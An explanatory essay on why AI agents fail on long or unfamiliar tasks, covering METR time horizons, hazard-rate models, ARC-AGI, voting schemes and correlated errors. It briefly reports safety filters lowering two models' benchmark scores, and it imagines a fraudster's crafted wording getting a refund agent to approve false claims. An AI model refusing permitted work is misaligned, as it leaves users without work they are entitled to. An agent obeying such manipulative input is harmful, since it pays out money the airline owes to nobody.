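Data from OpenAI suggest that AI agents are improving on both shorter and longer tasks, but that their success varies widely by type of work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. These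 are internal estimates, and they cover only OpenAI's own research tasks.

GDPx, a test that covers more fields, also showed large differences. The research firm SemiAnalysis announced it on 2 November 2026, and its long tasks are modelled on real work in 11 fields. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, that every model scored zero in law, and that only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Some of the differences come from safety filters, which SemiAnalysis says lowered the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

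Shared progress makes a system much more likely to be reliable in all 1,000 uses on a list, but it may not be enough if the list keeps growing. Even if developers solve the general problem in the example, each use still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling short, so a list of 100,000 uses would contain about ten inadequate ones. To keep up, the system would have to become more dependable in new uses as people added them.

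### A changing world and a moving standard

A system can fall short in new conditions because the world has changed or because people have given it harder work. These causes require different responses, but discussions of unfamiliar inputs often treat them as one.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. It can raise the failure rate even if the system doesn't change. Suppose the refund agent fails on 0.08% of ordinary requests and 2% of requests about storms. In a normal month, when storms account for 1% of requests, the overall failure rate is about 0.1%. In a week when they account for 60%, it is 1.2%, about 12 times as high.

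Both the mix of requests and the correct answers can change. If the airline shortens its refund window, a request that deserved approval in May could deserve refusal in June. An agent that looks up the current policy can handle this better than one that relies on memory. The airline can also watch for changes in the mix, retrain the agent and send unusual requests to staff, although it may notice a change only after the agent has made some wrong decisions.

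People choose to give AI systems harder work, as the airline did when it extended its refund agent to rebooking. They are more likely to do this as models improve, because they have little reason to try an agent on rebooking until it can handle refunds.

A thought experiment separates the effect of unfamiliar inputs from that of new uses. Suppose someone lists every present use of AI with the failure rate it can tolerate, and the list is then fixed. If AI is too unreliable for 300 of 1,000 listed uses, and engineers fix half of the remaining cases each year, fewer than one would be left on average after nine years. Distribution shift could reopen some gaps, and a use that tolerated no failure might never be fixed, but new uses and stricter tolerances could not create more gaps.

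If people also add 100 inadequate uses each year, and engineers still fix half of all inadequate uses by the end of the year, the number left falls from 300 to 200, then 150, and eventually levels off at 100. Half of the new uses become adequate within a year and 97% within five, so there can always be some gap even if no particular gap is permanent.

### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests show how the standard for AI systems can change. Each task in the first two versions gives the system a few pairs of small coloured grids. It must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply that rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's contest, says that the tasks are meant to be hard for AI systems but easy for people. Two people who attempted the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%.

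AI systems have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 as of July 2026. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* already described both earlier versions as effectively saturated, meaning scores were too high to show much more progress.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a series of moves. François Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while leading AI systems scored below 1%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

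The September figure depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The standard figure is fairer for comparing GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models.

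These results count against a strong reading of the third premise, that success never carries over to unfamiliar inputs. The games were new to the players, and GPT-6 Astra often learned them quickly. With the second harness, it used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even in games they could solve.

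But the games are only partly unfamiliar. They share a format and have fixed rules and definite goals, so a model can use what it has learned about such games in general. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are less complex than the real world, and GPT-6 Astra scored only 9.6% on the more realistic tasks of GDPx.

The low scores at each launch are weak evidence of a permanent gap, because the designers look for tasks that current systems cannot do. ARC Prize says its tests must advance as AI does, and it is already considering what the next generation should measure. Each new test will show a gap at launch for as long as the designers can find such tasks. If they could no longer find any, that would be evidence against the argument from breadth.

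The design of a new test can conceal a reliability gap as well as exaggerate it. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program can mark them automatically. Such benchmarks leave out much of the messiness of real work, so high scores can overstate how well a system would do that work.

### Inputs chosen to cause failure

Some unfamiliar inputs come from people who want the system to fail. An average failure rate doesn't measure how well the system resists these people, because it weights each input by how often ordinary users send it.

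Suppose the refund agent wrongly approves one in a million requests from ordinary customers, or about one a year. A fraudster who discovers a wording that works can send it repeatedly, and the agent might wrongly approve every one of those requests. Its error rate on ordinary requests would not change.

This makes Suzuki and colleagues' work less reassuring. Someone who searches for errors may find ones that users almost never trigger by accident. The airline could limit how many requests one person can make, or how much the agent can pay without approval. Such limits reduce the damage from a failure even if nobody can find every input that causes one.

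### Restricting the domain

A developer can also narrow what the system accepts, much as driverless taxi companies limit their cars to particular areas. Suppose the airline lets its agent decide only refunds for its own tickets, in languages it has tested. These make up 800,000 of its million requests, and the agent gets 0.02% of them wrong. The agent would then make 160 wrong decisions a year instead of 1,000, but staff would have to handle the other 200,000 requests, 199,160 of which the agent would have decided correctly.

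Narrowing the domain also lets developers build a system around the domain's structure. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, small by current standards, that the company's researchers designed for grid puzzles and trained in a few hours on a single processor. With two attempts per task, it solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It solved only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of puzzle. This fits the no-free-lunch theorem, which leads one to expect that a close fit to one set of problems will help little on another.

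Commercial systems may also gain from specialization. In a press release, Partly (2026), a company that sells AI for car repair, says its Interpreter 3 model identified the exact variant of 19 in 20 cars, compared with 4 in 20 for the best general model. The company also says Interpreter 3 passed uncertain cases to a person and never named a wrong variant. Part of its advantage may come from better information, because it could use licensed manufacturer data, while the general models had only the car's identification number and the open web.

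Even in a narrow domain, an AI system may not be reliable enough. Interpreter 3's first choice was correct for 75% of parts, compared with 63% for the best general model. Both rates would be too low for a repair shop that ordered parts without checking them.

The restriction can fail if the system has to judge which requests are outside its domain. A form that accepts only the airline's own ticket numbers enforces the limit with a simple rule. An agent that reads free text, however, must recognise when a refund request has turned into a rebooking, and it can make that judgement wrongly as easily as any other when the message is unfamiliar.

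Conditions within a domain can change even when its boundary is well enforced. Carmakers release new models, and storms affect even an airline that sells only its own tickets. The airline can notice a change sooner because it has fewer kinds of request to monitor, but it may have to narrow the domain again until it has retested the agent.

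## How errors accumulate over long tasks

Even a familiar request can take many steps, and each step is another chance to fail. People usually credit the computer scientist Yann LeCun with the argument that this dooms language models on long tasks. If an agent makes an error with probability e at each step, its chance of finishing n steps without an error is

P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
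|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right would complete 99% of refund requests that take ten steps. If it had to rebook everyone on a cancelled flight, which might take 1,000 steps, it would finish without an error only 37% of the time.

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from an error. Changing any of these assumptions can change the result a great deal. Suppose errors are not independent and all occur in the harder half of the tasks, at a rate of 0.2% per step. The average rate is still 0.1%, but the agent completes 57% of 1,000-step tasks instead of 37%. Or suppose the agent notices and repairs nine errors out of ten. Then only one step in 10,000 leaves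 an uncorrected error, and the agent completes 90% of the tasks.

LeCun's version of the argument treats each token as a step, which makes the assumption that a model can't recover from errors especially doubtful. Most questions have many acceptable answers, so an unusual token often does no harm, and a model that writes a wrong figure can correct it in the next sentence.

### How METR measures long tasks

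Researchers can seldom count an agent's steps in a consistent way, so METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed specialists on most of 170 tasks. The shortest took a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the eight-hour tasks was to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results:

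p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time when t equals h, so h is its 50% time horizon. Its 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

A time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also counts only work that can't easily be split up, so 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems count as 1,000 one-hour tasks rather than one 1,000-hour task. By the same reasoning, the airline's million refund requests are a million short tasks, and a mistake in one does not affect the next.

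Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. In January 2026, after enlarging the set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the more recent doubling time at about four months. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

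The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons. In Zhao's analysis of METR's published runs, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours, and the slope of its curve implies an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of four hours and an implied 80% horizon of 42 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Zhao's curves imply about the same gap for seven of the ten strongest models in METR's newer data, but a gap of seven to ten times for the three with the longest horizons. If the gap is really wider for those three, they improved more at completing long tasks occasionally than at completing shorter ones dependably. The difference may not be real, because Zhao's method differs from METR's and the tasks give little information about such long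 horizons.

### What the horizons leave out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and can be marked automatically. Agents do worse on messier tasks, where feedback is unclear or the agent has to look for information. The people METR timed were new to each project. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, so an "eight-hour task" may be an hour's work for someone who knows the system.

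The estimates also depend on how researchers analyse the data. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, lowering its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so extending a horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

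*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results that METR released on 20 November 2026, which cover much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

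Horizons on real work also appear to be shorter. OpenAI's agents completed just under half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, so their 50% horizon on that work was a few hours. Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do on real research. He says OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

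### A half-life for AI agents

METR reports the length of task an agent can complete 50% and 80% of the time, but an airline would want to know the length it can complete 99% of the time. Ord (2025) proposed a way to estimate this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* His method uses a hazard rate, which is the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it hasn't failed so far.

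Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing given that it hasn't failed yet, is roughly constant for each minute a task would take a person. This is LeCun's formula with minutes instead of tokens, and it gives each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The predicted chance of success is the same whether an hour's work is counted as one task or as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed.

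Under this model, the horizon at success rate p is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon:

t(p) / t(50%) = ln p / ln 0.5

If an agent's chance of failing per minute stays constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. The fraction is about a seventh for a 90% success rate and about a seventieth for 99%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 11 hours would therefore have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

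The 50% horizon is about 70 times as long as the 99% horizon, so the 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings later. That delay is two years at four months per doubling, and a little over three years at the slower rate of 196 days. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten, which adds another 13 months at the faster rate. These delays are short for a supposedly permanent limit, but the estimates are right only if the trend continues and the hazard is constant.

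METR's data do not perfectly fit Ord's constant-hazard model, which implies that the 80% horizon should be about three times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter. Ord considered the difference small enough to be noise for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% and 80% horizons were 59 and 15 minutes. But noise should push the factor below three for some models and above three for others, and the measured range is entirely above three.

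OpenAI's estimates also deviate from Ord's model, with success falling more slowly on long tasks than the model predicts. The model assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of failure is the same at every point in a task, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks should therefore complete about 21% of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI's agents completed 35%.

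### Whether the hazard falls as a task goes on

A natural explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises during a task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, compared with 0.37 for people. Larger models had a lower hazard overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

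In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this evidence and withdrew his earlier hypothesis. A comparison of three curves with the same 50% horizon of ten hours shows that the change matters most at high success rates.

| Shape of the hazard | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 9 minutes | 3.2 hours | 25% |
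| Falling (k = 0.6, Ord's typical agent) | 31 seconds | 1.5 hours | 35% |
| Falling faster (k = 0.37, people) | 0.4 seconds | 28 minutes | 41% |

A falling hazard therefore helps with long tasks but makes 99% reliability harder to reach. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about ten doublings behind the 50% horizon instead of six. At the current pace, ten doublings take about three and a half years.

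However, the curve is probably unreliable that far from the data. Taken literally, the last row means that a person with an even chance of completing a ten-hour task would fail more than 1% of the time on any task longer than 0.4 seconds. Hamilton also found that METR's own curve fits about as well as the Weibull curve. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve, but concludes that nobody knows which is right.

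Measuring the 99% horizon directly would settle the question. METR says that this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton estimates that it might take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart where failures are rarest.

### Why a falling curve does not prove a falling hazard

In November 2026, Zhao showed that METR's curves, however accurately measured, cannot establish that the hazard falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curves even if it doesn't.

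Suppose that, at every length, half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. These chances never change during a task.

| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
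| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% | 18% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 0.1% | 36.5% | 11% |

The agent fails most hard tasks early, so almost all of its successes on longer tasks are on easy ones. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes much safer after the first hour.

Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any Weibull curve with k below 1, so Hamilton's low k values are compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty with constant hazards, a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, which would look like a steeply falling hazard.

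On METR tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest.

Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. In the example, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 81% of the easy one-hour tasks and 1% of the hard ones, an average of 41%. Its success rate on a single two-hour task is also 41%, because two one-hour runs carry the same risk as one two-hour run when the hazard is constant.

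If the hazard fell during a task, the second hour of a two-hour task would be safer than the first. A two-hour task would then be easier than two one-hour runs, and only a longer task would be as hard as both runs together. If the hazard rose, a task of less than two hours would be as hard. In Zhao's model, the chance of succeeding twice on a task of length t equals the chance of succeeding once on a task of length

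2^(1/k) × t

where k now describes the hazard within each task, not the shape of the average curve.

For the ten strongest models in METR's newer data, succeeding twice on a task was as likely as succeeding once on a task only 1.3 to 1.7 times as long, which suggests that the hazard rises. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In METR's older data, the rise was statistically significant for all five of the strongest models. In the newer data, it was significant for nine of the ten strongest models when Zhao used all the tasks with repeated runs, but for none when he used only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

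The conclusion rests on several assumptions that Zhao says the data cannot verify:

- Repeated runs of the same task are independent, apart from sharing its difficulty.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks, for each minute of human time, is the same at every length.
- METR's decisions about which tasks to run again did not depend on the results in a way that distorts the comparison.
- The average success rate follows METR's type of curve.
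- A long task is like a short one that continues for longer.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because METR never tests the same task at several lengths. An eight-hour task may be harder from the start than a one-hour task, not just longer. In that case, Zhao's result would mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time humans need, and it would not show what happens during a task. AI assistants also did much of the mathematical work, although Zhao checked the proofs and results.

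### Experiments that count each step

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving models a task whose steps are all equally difficult. Each model received a list pairing common words with numbers. At each turn, it had to look up one or more words and add their numbers to a running total. The model had all the information and instructions it needed, so any failure was in carrying out the plan. The researchers could also check whether the model updated the total correctly at each turn, even if an earlier mistake had made the total wrong.

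Models that were almost perfect on the first turn became less accurate as the task went on. Larger models completed many more turns than smaller ones, even though both could easily complete a single turn.

The growing length of the text was one possible cause of the errors. To look for another, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of mistakes. At the same turn, the model made more new mistakes when its history contained more of them, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model predicts text that fits its context, so a context full of errors can make further errors more likely.

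LeCun's formula is too optimistic for these models because their error rate rises as earlier errors make later ones more likely, an effect called self-conditioning. Making the models larger did not remove self-conditioning, but models that reasoned at length before each answer did not show it and could complete much longer tasks. The problem was therefore specific to one way of using language models, and developers have already found a remedy, at least for this simple task.

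Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks like a small gain on a short test, but it raises the length of task an agent can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693.

### Whether agents repair their own mistakes

Agents can often recover from mistakes in real tasks. When a program crashes, for example, the agent can read the error message and try something else. Kwa and colleagues examined a sample of failed runs by two models, GPT-4 from November 2023 and the later o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. The researchers concluded that better adaptation to mistakes was one of the main reasons for longer horizons.

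o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4 did, but both models are now old. o1's failures were also on harder tasks, so the two sets of failures are not directly comparable. Neither set includes runs in which a model made a mistake, repaired it and succeeded, so they cannot be used to calculate how often the models repair their mistakes.

An agent can repair only the mistakes it detects. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models on their simulated airline desk could not distinguish their correct answers from their incorrect ones. This matters less when the environment reveals the error. If the refund agent enters a booking number that does not exist, the database rejects it and the agent can check the number. But if the agent misreads the policy and pays an invalid claim, the payment goes through and nothing prompts it to reconsider.

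Ord and Hamilton both suggest that people may be better than AI systems at correcting their earlier mistakes. Ord noted that METR's human testers succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would have reduced this to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Zhao's objection applies here too, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Ord pointed out that a mixture of more and less skilled people would also produce it.

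### Whether compounding sets a permanent limit

As the compounding argument predicts, today's agents are much less reliable on long tasks than on short ones. An agent that succeeds half the time on 11-hour tasks can still fail one in five tasks that take little more than an hour. When work needs 99% reliability, agents can probably handle only tasks that take minutes or less, although nobody has measured this limit well.

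The formula sets no minimum failure rate for a task of fixed length, but high reliability demands very low error rates per step. To complete 1,000 steps 99% of the time, an agent needs an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step, and for 99.9% it needs about one in a million. The failure rate on a fixed mix of tasks can approach zero if engineers can keep reducing the error rate per step toward zero. The growth in time horizons suggests that they have been reducing the per-step rate on METR's tasks.

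Not every failed step has to end the task. Suppose an airline divides a 1,000-step rebooking job into ten parts of 100 steps and checks each part before the next begins. An AI agent with 99.9% accuracy per step gets each part right about 90% of the time. If the checks catch every mistake and each new attempt is independent, the agent needs about 11 attempts on average to complete all ten parts. Real checks miss some errors, and some errors may be impossible to undo, such as giving away a passenger's seat. Still, researchers have used voting to check each step and get a system of language models through a million-step puzzle without an error.

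If tasks can be of any length, an agent with a constant error rate above zero cannot be adequately reliable on all of them, because its chance of success approaches zero as the number of steps grows. The same is true of people and ordinary machines. This becomes a practical problem if people keep giving agents longer tasks as the agents improve. If errors occur at a constant rate, an agent whose error rate halves while its tasks double in length fails as often as before.

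## Redundancy, voting and checking

Engineers can lower the error rate of each step with the same model by running the step several times and comparing the answers, or by checking each answer before anything depends on it. This is the strongest case that people can close reliability gaps, because engineers have long known how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts.

### Von Neumann's reliable machine

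In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), John von Neumann studied computers whose components sometimes give the wrong output. A simple remedy is to do every calculation three times and take the majority answer. If each result is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are wrong about once in 3,400 calculations.

The component that takes the vote can fail too. If it fails once in 1,000 calculations, the final answer is wrong at least about that often, however many copies feed into it. Von Neumann therefore avoided relying on any single component. His design carries each signal on a bundle of parallel wires and takes the value that the great majority of them carry. Layers of voting components correct errors in the bundle before too many accumulate. If each component fails independently and rarely enough (the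 limit in his design was roughly 1% of the time), the chance of a wrong result falls towards zero as engineers add wires.

The error approaches zero but never reaches it. Voting is in one respect easier with language models than with von Neumann's components, because ordinary software can count the models' votes and almost never miscounts.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for the 20 disks in the experiment. In earlier tests, leading models working alone had usually managed five or six disks, and their success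 rate fell to zero beyond that.

The researchers gave every move to a separate agent. Each agent's prompt contained a fixed strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The agent replied with the next move and the resulting position. Because it never saw the reasoning behind earlier moves, a history of mistakes could not cause it to make more.

For each move, a program collected replies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next agent. The program threw away any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. In preliminary trials, the reasoning behind such replies had often been confused.

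The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. Meyerson and colleagues had first measured several models' error rates on a sample of moves and found that the more advanced ones were not much better. They estimated that gpt-4.1-mini would finish the puzzle for thousands of dollars less than the other commercial models they considered. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, looked even cheaper, but the service that ran it was less dependable. Each move needed at least three votes, so the experiment required more than three million replies.

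### How a small lead removes most errors

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If p is 99%, a correct vote is 99 times as likely as a wrong one. When one answer leads by k votes, the odds that it is right are therefore 99ᵏ to 1. In general, the chance that the winner is wrong is

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

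With p at 99%, the formula gives these results for the 20-disk puzzle.

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 5 | 5.1 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead divides the expected number of errors by about 99. Raising the lead from three to four adds a third to the cost and makes a run that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. A lead of three was enough in the experiment because gpt-4.1-mini was wrong on only about one move in 1,000.

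The total number of votes grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, s. The required lead rises with the logarithm of s, so the total is proportional to s × ln s. A 30-disk puzzle has about 1,000 times as many moves as a 20-disk one. With 99% accuracy per vote, a 95% chance of a perfect run would require a lead of six votes instead of four, so the longer puzzle would need about 1,500 times as many votes in total.

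These savings depend on splitting the task into very small steps. At 99% accuracy per move, an agent that made 1,000 moves before each vote would almost never get them all right, and two such agents would rarely agree. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the expected cost would be more than 10,000 times higher than with one move per agent.

The compounding argument therefore fails for tasks like this one. A model can complete a task of any given length as reliably as its users want, even if its error rate per step stays fixed.

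### What voting needs in order to work

The puzzle suits the method unusually well because a short computer program can solve it, every move is about equally hard, and the agents received the strategy in their prompts. Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test whether models can carry out a plan, and they leave open whether models can devise one this reliably. They also had agents split up a problem themselves, and they call the results on multiplying large numbers promising. They ask whether some important tasks cannot be split into small steps, or whether finding the split would take too much computation.

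When an airline rebooks everyone on a cancelled flight, the passengers compete for the same seats, so the best choice for one depends on the others. If the airline split the job by passenger, an agent that saw only one passenger could not take the others into account.

For voting to work, the right answer must also be the most common one at each step. Voting can then raise 60% accuracy on a step to almost 100%, but it makes the outcome worse when the wrong answer is more common. If a model gives the wrong answer on a step 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes raises the error rate to 77%, and a lead of ten raises it to 98%.

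If the model's most common answer is wrong on one step in 10,000, voting would produce about 100 errors over a million steps. Requiring a larger lead in votes would only make those errors more certain. Average accuracy would hardly show the problem, since these steps could lower it by at most 0.01 percentage points.

Testing a sample of steps could easily miss it too. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini try 10,000 random moves twice each, and it got none of them wrong on both tries. A sample of that size would contain none of the bad steps 37% of the time. The full run showed that the puzzle had no such step, or at least none that the voting failed to correct, but the researchers could tell only because they knew the correct answer for every move.

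### When copies fail together

A common-cause failure is an error that several copies make together because they share its cause. Even the Hanoi experiment had some. If mistakes had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. The number was much higher when the researchers kept long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. The main benefit of discarding those replies was that it removed some of the shared errors. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle, for no obvious reason.

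Even a small share of common-cause failures limits what redundancy can do. Suppose each copy of the refund agent is wrong on 1% of requests, and every copy makes the same mistake in a tenth of those cases. A majority vote among three copies reduces the failure rate to about 0.12%. A thousand copies could not bring it below 0.1%, because voting cannot correct a mistake that every copy makes.

Writing the copies separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, to decide whether a simplified missile-defence system should launch an interceptor. They ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But two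 or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if failures were independent, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. Some inputs were hard to handle, and programmers working separately made mistakes on the same ones.

Language models have far more in common than those students did, including much of their training data. Pan and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn engineers not to multiply the agents' failure rates as if the failures were independent. For two agents that each fail 1% of the time, multiplying gives a joint failure rate of one in 10,000, but if half of each agent's failures are shared, the real rate is at least one in 200.

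Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

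Part of that agreement could come from faulty answer keys, since two good models that give the right answer to a wrongly marked question appear to share a mistake. Joint failures can also become rarer as models improve, even if their errors become more correlated. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time and share 40% of their mistakes fail together on 4% of questions. If their error rates fell to 1% and they shared 80% of their mistakes, they would fail together on only 0.8%. They would then be safer as a pair, although voting would offer less improvement over a single model.

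Engineers can also make the copies differ more. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote or using different models. But the refund agent's copies might all misread an ambiguous sentence in the airline's policy, and rewording the customer's message would not help with that. A check that uses other information, such as the payment record, is more likely to expose a shared mistake than another reading of the policy.

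### The limits of an imperfect checker

A checker can do better than a vote when recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. The system generates an answer, tests it and tries again if the test fails. Programmers work this way with unit tests, which are small programs that run new code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

Unit tests seldom cover every case, so some wrong programs pass. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, worked out what this means for a system that keeps trying until its checker accepts an answer. Suppose each attempt at a task is right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is then

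P(right | accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If p is 60% and f is 10%, about 94% of accepted answers are correct. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't change that percentage. To reach 99.9% with the same generator, the checker could accept at most about one in 670 wrong answers.

Retrying until an answer passes a checker is riskier on tasks that the model cannot do at all, because any answer that passes is wrong. If each wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 65% within ten attempts and more than 99% within 50. More attempts therefore make the system more likely to return a wrong answer as verified, when reporting that it found no solution would have been harmless. When Stroebl and colleagues counted a wrong answer as worse than none, the best number of attempts was finite and could be fewer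 than ten.

In the same work, weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed the unit tests on two standard coding benchmarks. No number of attempts by a weak model could therefore match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. Those models are now old, but the formula applies to any generator and checker.

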